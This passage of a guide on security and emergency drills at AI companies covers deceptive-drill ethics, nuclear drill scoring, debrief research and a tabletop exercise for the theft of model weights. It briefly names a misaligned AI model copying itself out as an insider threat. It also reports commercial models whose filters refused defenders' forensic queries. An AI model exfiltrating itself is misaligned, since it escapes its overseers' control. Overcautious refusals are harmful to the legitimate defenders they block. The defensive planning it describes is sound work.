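| Can people carry out the steps? | Nothing | Before it starts |
| Does the monitoring system raise an alert? | Nothing | Before it starts |
| Does the on-call engineer answer at night? | The exact time | When the engineer acknowledges the page |
| Do staff report suspicious emails? | The time and the wording | When they report the email or click on it |
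| Does an analyst recognise a theft in progress and report it? | The time and the method | When the analyst reports it, or at a fixed time limit |
| How do people behave when they are in fear? | Everything | The company should not run this test |

Drills can serve most purposes with no surprise, or only a few seconds of it. The main exception is testing whether a human analyst can detect a theft, because the test doesn't work if the analyst knows the alert is fake. The company can first copy a large, harmless file along the route a thief might use and check whether the monitoring system raises an alert. That test requires no deception, and if no alert appears, there is no point in testing the analyst yet.

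If the alert does appear, testing the analyst requires a small deceptive drill. Ending the deception as soon as it has served its purpose can limit the harm. When analysts take the job, the company should tell them that it runs such tests. The control cell watches throughout and tells the analyst the truth when the analyst reports the alert, before anyone wakes colleagues, calls the police or confronts a suspect. If four hours pass without a report, the company has its result and should end the test. Nothing in the test should suggest that anybody's life is in danger.

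The last row of the table is different because the organisers want to observe the fear itself. A single deceptive drill shows how one group behaved on one day. Afterwards, staff know their employer is willing to fake an emergency, so they may doubt the next alarm, and the method works less well each time. Companies can learn more about behaviour under real pressure from their own incidents and near misses. To let people practise under stress, they can use short deadlines and conflicting evidence in an announced exercise. Pilots find simulators demanding even though they know they cannot crash.

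### Accusations, blame and calls at night

Theft scenarios often need a suspect, and an employee of the AI company is a plausible one. If the organisers use a real employee's name, colleagues may spend two hours discussing whether she is a spy, and some may remember that discussion after they have forgotten the lesson. Choosing her because she was born abroad or has just resigned would also be discriminatory. The suspect should be an invented employee with an invented account, played by a member of the control cell if the scenario needs an interview. Participants should not search a real colleague's messages. If they come across real misconduct, they should stop and report it to the people who normally investigate it.

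An invented suspect does make the drill less realistic in one way, because people are reluctant to suspect a friend. The facilitator can ask, without naming anyone, what the group would do if the account belonged to somebody in the room.

Senior people often watch exercises, and an engineer who freezes in front of the chief executive may reasonably worry about promotion. People who expect to be punished for mistakes will hide them, and the company will lose the information it ran the exercise to get. Organisers should promise in writing that results will not affect pay or performance reviews, and should record mistakes by role instead of by name. Still, somebody who repeatedly cannot revoke a credential should not be on call alone. The company can offer that person more practice and then a separate, announced test that everyone on the rota must also pass.

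Night paging drills also disrupt people's sleep. A test at noon finds most faults in a contact list just as well. A night call additionally tests only whether the phone rings through its silent setting and whether the person wakes up, so a company needs few of them. If it pages one person a month from a rota of twenty, each will be woken about once every twenty months. Organisers should page only people who are already on call, skip anyone who handled a real incident the night before, and let the person they wake start late the next day. The test ends when the engineer answers, so nobody should have to open a laptop or drive to the office.

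### Papers that describe the company's weaknesses

A good theft scenario is also useful to thieves, because it may name the account that can reach the model weights, the alert that arrives an hour late and the manager without whom nobody will act. Schools face a similar problem. Everytown points out that many school shooters are current or former pupils, who may have learned the school's response in its drills. At an AI company, an insider planning a theft could take part in the exercise.

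The company should protect these papers as carefully as details of an unfixed software flaw. Organisers should keep them off the system that the thief has entered in the scenario, and should collect printed copies at the end. Nobody should run an outside transcription service during the discussion. A scenario about a dangerous capability does not need to include the dangerous information. Organisers need only tell the group that the model gave a tester working instructions for a known biological threat.

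Too much secrecy would prevent anyone from fixing the problems a drill finds, so it helps to give each group only the material it needs. Participants see only the injects, the control cell keeps the document that explains the true cause and the weaknesses behind it, and each engineer who has to repair something sees only the finding about that repair. In the same way, all staff should know how to report a suspicious transfer, but only a few need to know what size of transfer triggers an alert.

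### A check before the exercise

Organisers can go through the following check in about fifteen minutes. If they cannot answer one of the questions, they should postpone the exercise.

| Subject | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|
| Consent | Do participants know what kinds of exercise their role involves, including any tests that begin without warning? |
| Opt-outs | Can anyone decline or leave without giving a reason, and who will take over the role? |
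| Outsiders | Who else might see or hear the exercise and believe it, and have the organisers told them? |
| Stopping rules | Who can stop it, with what words, and at what time does any deception end regardless of the result? |
| Debriefing | When will everyone learn what was real, and who will check on them that day and again a few weeks later? |
| Papers | Who holds copies of the scenario, and when will they return or destroy them? |

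Consent is hard to obtain at work because employees may not feel free to refuse their manager. They should therefore be able to opt out through somebody else, such as a member of the control cell from another department. A person who opts out of a night call or a theft scenario can still learn the procedure in a daytime drill. People who opt out of an exercise should keep the job it prepares them for, unless they cannot do that job safely without the exercise.

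Somebody outside the planning team should review the answers and have the power to cancel the drill. *National Academies Report Inspires Actionable School Safety Strategies* (Romatelli, 2026) describes a precedent in Arizona, where the school psychologist Stacy Anderson and her colleagues worked with district leaders to revise presentations about active-shooter drills before schools used them. At the Hawthorn Center, the employee who had to announce the gunmen tried to ask whether it was a good idea, according to a lawyer who spoke to her, but her supervisors ordered her to do it anyway.

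## Measuring performance, debriefing and fixing what an exercise finds

Once organisers have decided that an exercise is safe to run, they have to choose whether to train people or test them. Most want to do both, but the two aims interfere with each other.

### Why one drill rarely trains and tests well

Gwynne and colleagues argue that an evacuation drill can train people or assess them, but that doing both takes a great deal of effort, care and resources, which organisers often lack. Assessment requires observers or cameras in the right places and a group of participants like the one that would face a real fire. Training requires a discussion afterwards and time to go over mistakes. Organisers often record few results. They also tend to excuse people with medical problems and staff whose work cannot stop, so a good evacuation time may describe only the people who were easiest to evacuate.

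More resources would not remove the whole conflict. A good trainer who sees an engineer open the wrong tool will speak up, and after that nobody can tell how long the engineer would have needed alone. Grading also interferes with training, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Grading can distort the measurement too. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who pooled the research on debriefing in 2013, cite studies of performance appraisal in which raters were typically less accurate when they knew their ratings would affect decisions about staff.

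The simplest solution is to test first and train afterwards. The team goes through the exercise once without help while evaluators record a few points agreed in advance. Controllers may answer questions as a cloud provider or a journalist would, but give no hints. After the last scored step, a trainer has the team repeat whatever went wrong, with as much coaching as it wants. Testing before training also gives a more accurate result, since a warm-up would raise the score. Responders who are still learning the procedure should only train, since the company would learn nothing new from scoring them.

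### How American nuclear plants score their drills

The American nuclear industry has scored emergency drills in a standard way for more than two decades. Real emergencies are too rare to show how well plants respond. UCS's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists 29 events of the lowest emergency class and three of the next in 2013, and nothing more serious. The four classes, as NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines them, are the basis of the scoring. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plants.)

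| Class | What has happened | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Something could reduce the plant's safety or points to a security threat | Staff get ready and begin to handle information systematically |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or could, or a security event threatens staff or equipment | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
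| Site Area Emergency | Major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres fill, monitoring teams go out, and staff who would evacuate nearby areas take up their posts |
| General Emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Measures to protect the public begin |

Each class has its own actions, so once someone declares it, nobody needs to argue about what to do first. The classes also make scoring possible, because written limits on instrument readings and other conditions determine which class is correct.

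The scoring rules appear in a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Under the 2013 version (NEI, 2013), a plant names in advance the decisions it will score, which the guideline calls opportunities. These include each expected declaration of an emergency class, each recommendation to the authorities on whether the public should shelter or leave, and the first notification of either. A General Emergency therefore produces four opportunities: the declaration, the recommendation and a notification of each.

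To succeed, staff must declare the correct class within 15 minutes after the readings that call for it are available, and reach the first outside authority within another 15. On the notification form, they must give the right class and state whether radioactive material is escaping and whether the event is real or a drill. A form that leaves out the last point fails, which is a sensible rule given what happened in Hawaii.

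The plant then divides its successes by its opportunities over the past two years. A plant that scores 90% or more is in the green band and handles its own corrections. The NRC may increase its oversight below 90% and gets involved in the corrections below 70%. In the guideline's example, a plant with 75 successes in 84 opportunities scores 89.3%, just below the green band.

Several rules make the score harder to manipulate. A plant cannot remove an opportunity because the result was bad. If a controller prompts somebody, that opportunity counts as a failure. Declaring an emergency when no limit has been crossed is also a failure, so a crew cannot do well by always raising the alarm. Staff may use the 15 minutes to assess the event, but not to try to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. Under NRC guidance, information that emerges after an event has no bearing on whether the decision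 was right.

### What a good score can hide

Nuclear plants write their own drill scenarios, so scoring the drills gives them a reason to write easy ones. NEI's guideline even lets a plant choose in advance not to score a hard decision. If a scenario would expose people more than ten miles away to dangerous radiation, the plant must still recommend how to protect them, but it may exclude that recommendation from the score because staff have to improvise it. An AI company could similarly score how fast engineers revoke a credential but not whether anyone dared to withdraw the model. A high score would then add to the false confidence that routine drills already produce.

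NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes another weakness, which is that a plant could use the same few people every year and coach them through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counts. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, the share of people in key roles who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years, with a target of 80%. Coaches and controllers count as having taken part, but observers do not. Where a role involves a scored decision, the plant gets credit for participation only if the result also goes into its score, so it cannot meet the target by putting weaker staff in unscored drills.

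Regulators can also limit the choice of scenarios. According to emails published by NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, NRC guidance prescribes scenario elements for every emergency team to practise over an eight-year cycle. An AI company could have someone outside the response team choose the scenario and report the hardest decision the scenario involved next to the score.

The 90% threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and estimated that plants had failed 51 of about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They counted every opportunity as a success unless an inspector had reported a problem, so the true rate may have been lower. They then used the square root of the success rate, 9.7 percentage points, as its standard deviation. They subtracted this from 96 and rounded the result up to 90. The NRC acknowledges that the method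 may not be rigorous.

The usual formula for the standard deviation of a proportion gives a much smaller figure. The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over two years, which makes the standard deviation √(0.96 × 0.04 / 120), or 1.8 percentage points. The 90% threshold is therefore more than three standard deviations below the 96% average. A plant that falls below the threshold almost certainly has a real problem, but one that has slipped from 96% to 92% is still rated green.

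A plant can also improve its score by holding more drills. A plant with 106 successes in 120 opportunities (88%) needs only 20 more successes in a row to reach 90%. The NRC considers this an advantage, since the extra drills give staff more practice. That is a good argument if the purpose is training, but the higher score may only mean that the plant has added easy successes to the same 14 failures.

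### A score sheet for an AI exercise

An AI company can adopt the best features of this system, which are a small number of scored decisions, written criteria and a clock, without copying its single percentage score. The proposed sheet below separates the stages of a response so that the company can see how long each one took.

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | The result is correct if |
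|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The first evidence reaches a screen or inbox | Somebody reports a possible incident | The report describes the evidence accurately |
| Classify | Responders have the report and the evidence they need | Somebody declares a severity level | The level matches the company's written criteria |
| Name a commander | Somebody has declared the level | One person accepts the role | Everyone asked gives the same name |
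| Decide | The commander has taken over | The commander states a decision and somebody logs it | It is on the list of acceptable decisions and within the commander's authority |
| Act | The decision is in the log | An observer confirms the effect | The action worked, for example because the old credential now fails |
| Notify | Somebody has declared the level | Each person on the list confirms receipt | The right people have the right facts, marked as an exercise |

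Suppose a team takes 8 minutes to detect an incident, 34 to classify it, 3 to name a commander, 15 to decide and 40 to act. The sheet shows that classifying and acting took 74 of the 100 minutes, so clearer criteria and faster tools would help more than better monitoring. A manager who knew only the total might buy a better monitoring system instead. The company can set its time limits after a few runs show what is achievable. The nuclear limit of 15 minutes suits operators who compare instrument readings with fixed thresholds, but it may be too short for judging an ambiguous test result.

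If a team never finishes a step, the evaluator should write "not done" and count it as a failure. Leaving it blank would remove the slowest responses from the average and make the team look faster.

Correctness is harder to judge than time. Before the exercise, the organisers should list the acceptable decisions at each point, given only the evidence the team could have had by then. Two evaluators should score separately and compare their sheets. They should also note where each failure arose. Gwynne and colleagues distinguish several levels, from one warden's use of a fire extinguisher to coordination between the fire and ambulance services. In an AI company, a late notification may result from a press officer's mistake, a poor handover from engineering, or a government contact who did not answer the phone, and each needs a different fix.

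### What the records of an exercise can predict

Computer logs and messages can supplement the evaluators' notes. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) analysed five exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia, each with up to 18 tasks, in which 76 learners in 23 teams handled simulated cyberattacks for about 90 minutes at a time. The researchers rated the level of thinking each task required, on a scale from recalling a fact to creating something new, and compared it with the highest level shown in the team's emails. A team might, for example, only acknowledge a message when the task required it to judge whether to inform the authorities.

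The researchers gave each task a mismatch score of zero, one or two. Each additional point reduced the odds of completing the task by about 35% (95% confidence interval 10% to 52%). That would lower a team's chance of success from 80% to about 72%. But the ratings and mismatches together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The measure was also crude, because a task without any emails scored two, although most such tasks were simple and required no email, such as blocking an internet address.

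The researchers then tested how well a statistical model could tell completed tasks from uncompleted ones. The score was the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen completed task above a randomly chosen uncompleted one, so guessing would score 50%. Ratings of the thinking in the emails scored 54%, the text of emails and logs scored 73%, and counts and timings from the logs also scored 73%. Text and counts together scored 80%. Part of this success may be trivial, since a log of what a team did is close to a record of whether it finished. The study cannot show that changing how teams write would make them succeed. The results still give a company good reason to save the logs and messages from every exercise, which costs almost nothing.

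Human ratings need more caution. Three coders classified the emails using a written codebook, and their agreement was only 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evaluators at an AI company who judge whether a decision was "reasonable" will probably disagree at least as often.

### How little twenty results can show

A company that scores five steps in each of four drills a year has 20 results. If the team succeeds in 18, its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the team could be excellent or mediocre. A nuclear plant with the same score over 120 opportunities would have an interval of about 83% to 94%.

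A 90% threshold would therefore let many weak teams through when a drill has few steps. A team that gets 80% of steps right on average has about a one in five chance of scoring 90% or better on 20 steps, but less than a one in a hundred chance on 120 steps.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the 20 results were independent. The steps in one drill share the same people and scenario, so whatever makes a team fail one step can make it fail others. In Borchers and colleagues' exercises, the correlation between results from the same team was about 0.2. If the correlation between steps within a drill is the same, five steps in each of four drills give only as much information as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 11, independent steps.

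A company should not conclude much from a one-year rise from 80% to 90%, let alone pay bonuses for it. The individual failures are more useful than the percentage. A step that fails in three out of four drills deserves attention even without a confidence interval.

### What debriefing adds

People learn from those failures mainly by talking about them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants in total, and found that debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. They call this a 25% improvement, meaning that the average debriefed person or team would rank at about the 75th percentile of those without a debrief, instead of the 50th. The debriefs lasted only 18 minutes on average.

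The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Leaving out three samples with unusually large effects reduces the average to 0.54. The effect was 0.58 in studies that measured performance objectively and 1.07 in those that relied on somebody's rating, which suggests that people overestimate how much a debrief has helped. Many studies also did not assign participants at random. Still, debriefs worked about as well in the six samples from real work as in simulations.

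A later meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect, 0.79. That figure averages several kinds of outcome, including attitudes and knowledge, so it does not show that debriefs improve performance more than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found.

The two analyses seem to disagree about who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two of their samples had no facilitator. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies of Keiser and Arthur's work, reports that teams learn more when they lead the review themselves, while individuals do better with an expert. The later result is based on more studies. It also makes sense for an AI incident team, whose members may know the systems better than any facilitator, although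 a junior engineer may find it harder to contradict the head of security without a facilitator.

Keiser and Arthur also found that objective records, such as a video or documents, make reviews more effective, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with and without recordings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli reported a very large effect, 1.20, when the debrief dealt with the team's performance and researchers measured the team as a whole. Without the outliers, this effect falls to 0.55, not far above the 0.41 for team debriefs judged by individual performance. It still makes sense for a team that failed together to discuss how it worked together, but an effect as large as 1.20 is unlikely.

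For an AI company, this evidence supports a review of 20 to 30 minutes, immediately after the scored part of the exercise. An evaluator shows a timeline from the logs and then leaves the discussion to the team. The team compares what it expected with what happened, and works out why some things went well and what to change. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the American health research agency AHRQ, advises leaders to avoid blaming individuals and to end with lessons and goals. The evaluator should not reveal the score until the team has finished, because people stop trying to understand a mistake when they start arguing over the score.

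### How lessons get lost

Even a good debrief can fail to produce any changes. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviewed 22 published exercises in which hospitals and ambulance services rehearsed for disasters with many injured people. Participants generally became more familiar with the response and more confident, but only 13 of the papers (59%) reported any action that the organisers had taken or planned in response. The share of lessons that led to a real change may be lower still, because this count includes planned actions. However, some hospitals may have made changes that they did not publish.

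Ledbury and colleagues suspect that organisers put so much work into the scenario that they come to treat the exercise as the goal. Of the 22 exercises, 19 were live, which takes a lot of preparation. The review suggests practising parts of the response separately, such as calling in staff or restocking supplies. Smaller exercises would also leave more time to fix any problems. The problems found in the exercises, such as poor communication and unclear roles, largely matched those in reports on real disasters, so hospitals had often rehearsed the right things.

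The British government's pandemic preparations show how a lesson can be lost even after officials have written it down. In 2016, the government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a deadly influenza pandemic. In *Lloyd*, a news article on evidence to the Covid-19 public inquiry, Peters quotes the exercise's final report, which found the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. But the inquiry heard that central government kept the lessons secret from local government, which would have had to act on many of them.

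Other work also delayed the fixes. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, an article on the inquiry's findings, work on the recommendations from Cygnus was two years behind schedule by 2019. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then delayed it further, and it was still behind when Covid-19 arrived. Officials could reasonably have put those preparations first, because they dealt with a real and urgent risk.

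Cygnus also tested the response to influenza, but the next pandemic was Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) criticises the country's 2011 pandemic strategy for concentrating on influenza and giving too little thought to prevention. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die, which for 67 million people means up to 837,500 deaths. It treated being well prepared as being able to cope with deaths on that scale. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for the strategy, and nobody updated it before Covid-19.

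Fixing every problem found in Cygnus would therefore have helped, but probably not enough. People who rehearse a plan tend to find faults in how they carry it out, and can easily miss that the plan has the wrong aim. An AI company should reserve the last ten minutes of a review to ask whether the plan would have been right if everyone had followed it perfectly.

### From a finding to a repair

After the review, someone should write up each problem as a finding that states what happened and why. "Improve communication" is useless because nobody can tell when it is done. The examples below are invented. A real list would give people's names as well as their roles.

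| Finding | Owner | Due | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a credential took 40 minutes because the engineer on call lacked permission | Head of infrastructure | 14 days | Three engineers each revoke a test credential within ten minutes |
| Two people each believed that they were the incident commander | Head of security | 7 days | Every responder on the next two shifts gives the same name |
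| The group could not agree on a severity level because the criteria were vague | Head of safety | 30 days | Two groups that have not seen the case choose the same level |

Each finding needs one owner, since two people can each assume that the other is dealing with it. The owner must have the authority and budget to fix the problem, and if the owner leaves, a named successor takes over the finding. The company will not be able to fix everything. An executive who decides to leave a problem alone should record the reason and a date to review the decision.

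A finding should stay open until the failed step has passed three retests in a row, because adding a paragraph to the runbook does not prove that anyone can do what it describes. A single pass is not enough, since it is even weaker evidence than a run of faultless drills. The retests can be short and need not repeat the whole exercise. Using different people for the three attempts also shows whether the fix works for someone who was not at the debrief.

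Finally, somebody outside the response team should receive the results. This could be a board member, an internal auditor or an outside reviewer, as long as the head of the team does not control that person's pay. The Covid Inquiry's chair gave British ministers similar advice on a larger scale, recommending a single independent statutory body, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

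Every three months, the outsider needs to know how many findings are new, how many have passed their retest, how many are overdue and how many the company has decided not to fix. The outsider should also compare the evaluators' notes with the team's own list of mistakes. NRC inspectors similarly check whether a plant's critique of its own drill found the weaknesses and whether the plant corrected them. If a product launch or another emergency takes engineers away from a repair, the owner should have to ask the outsider for a new date and propose a temporary safeguard, such as putting on call a second engineer who already has the missing permission.

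## Rehearsing the theft of model weights

Because a thief takes only a copy of the weights, the model keeps working for customers and there may be no sign of the theft outside the logs. Nobody can verify a thief's promise to delete the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, and found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

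A company has to rehearse for a theft still in progress, which it must stop quickly, and for one that may have ended months earlier, where it has to work out what was taken and who needs to be told.

### Who might steal a model

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class and in weaker ones.

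| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

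METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 published company policies covered the security of model weights. How well the companies protect them is less clear. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

Later work has concentrated on the highest level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, proposed a national effort to reach it. The task force then published a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which describes the opponent as comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

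The levels help organisers choose an attacker for the exercise. A sensible choice is one class above what the company believes it can stop, since that attacker is the most likely to get through. The company's own level also affects how much it depends on its staff. RAND's benchmarks include protocols and funding for rapid incident response at SL2, but hardware limits on outgoing data only at SL4. Until a company has those limits, it relies on somebody acting on an alert in time.

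At least one exercise should involve an insider with legitimate access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company's security standard was not meant to stop insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned AI model that might try to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, though their draft has no measures specific to that case yet.

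### How long copying takes

The time to copy a model over a network is its size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 22 hours.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Copy a tenth of the size |
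|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |

The last column matters because a thief can make the stolen copy far smaller than the original, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. The times for a full copy are therefore upper bounds.

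A limit on outgoing traffic sets a deadline for the response. The example team in the discussion of score sheets took 100 minutes from the first evidence to a confirmed action. If the alert comes half an hour after copying begins, that team cuts the connection after 130 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, it would stop a full copy with three minutes to spare, but a thief with the smaller copy would have finished before the alert. To stop the smaller copy as well, the company would need a limit of about 100 megabits per second. In general:

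highest safe limit = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ (delay before the alert + response time)

Halving the total time in the brackets therefore protects the model as much as halving the limit. This is a strong argument for drills at a company that cannot lower its limit without slowing service to customers.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a limit so low that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Strict limits can hurt customers who need the model's output, but text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing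 the output would allow lower limits. These limits don't slow physical theft, such as carrying out a disk.

Alerts also have to be reliable enough for people to act on them. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 97% chance of at least one in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a company can repeat after every response from its model while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. But the test missed some very slow leaks over 250 responses. Leaks that slow would delay the theft of a whole model but could still expose small secrets.

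### The response, step by step

The roles below are a proposal. Each company should settle them before an incident, because the thief can keep copying the weights while the team looks for the right executive.

| Step | Who decides | Cost if there was no theft |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Security engineer on call | An hour of work for two or three people |
| Preserve evidence | Incident commander | Storage, and a delay before anyone can rebuild machines |
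| Contain | Engineer on call for one connection or account, incident commander for a training run | Anything from a failed backup to a halted training run |
| Establish what left | Head of security | Several days of specialists' time |
| Warn others | Chief executive or deputy, with legal advice | Embarrassment, and less attention to the next warning |
| Reduce what the thief can do | Chief executive or deputy | Needless emergency work by outsiders, and perhaps a wronged customer of a hosting company |

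To confirm an alert, the engineer compares the transfer with the approved ones. At Anthropic, anyone who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. A transfer without a matching approval is suspicious, but an approved one may still be a theft, since an insider can ask for access too.

If nobody has explained the transfer within 15 minutes, the engineer should cut the connection without asking further permission. At 100 megabits per second, at most about 11 gigabytes, or about 1% of the model, could be transferred in that time.

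Responders should start copying logs and the contents of machines at once, but this should not delay containment while data is leaving. The evidence can be hard to analyse, as it was after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the attack, reports that staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's actions. The models' safety filters blocked every query because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

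According to the security training company SANS, the attack ran for about four days without human direction, and the attacker left partly fabricated evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because staff could not tell stray benchmark code from real hacking tools. An AI developer's own models may refuse the same questions or run on the machines under attack. SANS advises testing an open-weight model for this work before an incident.

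False alarms can become expensive at the containment stage. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Halting it for three hours wastes $300,000. If a theft would cost $1 billion and halting the run would prevent it, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a theft is above 0.03%. But a company that halted its run for ten false alarms a week would lose $156 million a year. Cutting only the outgoing connection is far cheaper, provided the run can continue without it, which the company should check in advance.

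Investigators can start with the traffic limit to work out what data left. Six hours at 100 megabits per second carry at most 270 gigabytes, which is too little for a full copy but enough for a smaller one. They also have to look for earlier transfers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that research ideas can fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so traffic volume is no guide to their loss.

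The company should warn its cloud provider and other developers early, because the same thief may be inside their systems. Legal reporting duties set only a minimum. A useful early warning describes what the intruder did and how to detect it, without saying whether the theft succeeded.

The last step is the hardest. Thiergart notes that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, so withdrawing the public version of the model does nothing about the stolen one. The company can ask hosting companies to take copies down. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, notes that such requests are more promising for large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres, although a compressed copy may need less equipment. Brown and colleagues found that a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, is a cheap and fairly robust way to trace a stolen copy. The company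 can also help potential victims prepare. For example, if the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use its own copy to find them first and tell the software's makers.

### A three-hour tabletop exercise

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour tabletop exercise, its first on AI incidents, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. It brought government and industry together to work out how they would share information. Three hours should be enough for an exercise within one company.

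The participants are an incident commander, a security engineer, the heads of infrastructure and research, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive who can speak for the company. The group spends the first ten minutes on the rules and the stop phrase, the next 130 on the injects and 30 on the review. It uses the last ten minutes to assign an owner to each finding.

In this invented scenario, the model is one terabyte, outbound traffic is limited to 100 megabits per second, and unexplained traffic began at 1 a.m. on a Saturday. The facilitator displays a counter of the most data that could have left, so everyone can see the effect of waiting. The counter starts at 270 gigabytes and rises by 45 for each hour of scenario time until the group cuts the connection.

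| Exercise minute (scenario time) | Inject | Decision it should force | Good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Sat. 7:00) | An alert reports that outgoing traffic has been close to the limit for six hours. Backups also run at weekends | Who is in charge, and how long may they spend checking? | The group names a commander, works out that a full copy would be complete by about 11 p.m. and a smaller one much sooner, and sets a time to cut the connection |
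| 25 (7:15) | A chat message from the backup manager's account reads "That's mine, ignore it." She does not answer her phone | Can the group trust the usual chat system? | It moves to the backup channel and treats the message as unconfirmed |
| 40 (7:30) | Records show that a researcher, Alex Reed, got access on Friday. The colleague listed as approving it does not remember doing so | What should happen to the two accounts, and to Reed? | The group suspends both accounts, saves their logs and accuses nobody |
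| 60 (8:30) | The head of research warns that cutting the connection may stop a training run that costs $100,000 an hour | Is the evidence strong enough? | If the connection is still open, the commander cuts it within five minutes and logs the reason |
| 80 (10:00) | A caller from the cloud provider reports 180 gigabytes of unreadable data in a stranger's account and asks for a list of administrators | Is the caller genuine, and what does the company need? | Somebody calls back on the number in the contract, asks the provider to freeze the account and keep its records, and asks where the rest of the data went |
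| 100 (13:00) | Logs show a similar transfer eleven weeks ago. The company has deleted all older logs | What can the company say has left? | The group separates what it knows from what is possible, and plans for a complete copy |
| 115 (15:00) | A journalist has heard that the company has lost its newest model and will publish in 40 minutes | What does the company say, and who should hear it first? | It neither denies the theft nor guesses, and warns the provider, government contacts and staff before the story appears |
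| 130 (Mon. 9:00) | A hosting company reports a customer who is selling access to a very similar model | How can the company limit the harm? | It asks the host to save the evidence and suspend the customer, checks for a watermark and chooses which potential victims to warn |

The facilitator should wait until the review to reveal whether Reed, an invented employee, is guilty, because the group has to act before it could find out.

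A second version should end harmlessly. The first five injects stay the same, but the stranger's account turns out to belong to a contractor who set up a backup badly. The approver then finds the request he had forgotten. The group has to decide when it has enough evidence to stand down, restore access, apologise to Reed and correct any warnings it has sent. If the group cut the connection at 7:30, it still performed well, because that was the right decision given the evidence it had.

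### Practising what a discussion cannot test

Four parts of the response need hands-on drills. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining traffic limits with an established incident-response process and rapid revocation of access. For the revocation drill, the organisers create a test account with the same kinds of access a researcher has, including an open session and a key for an automated job. Engineers try to find and close every route, and an observer then tries each one to check that it no longer works.

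The team practises cutting a network path on a separate test section of the network. An observer continuously sends out a harmless file, and the clock stops when the file no longer arrives. The drill also shows whether engineers lock themselves out, whether a small training job survives and how long it takes to restore the connection. Thiergart and colleagues keep a general American security requirement to test regularly whether data can get out, but let each organisation decide how often. Testing every three months, alongside the team drill, would be reasonable.

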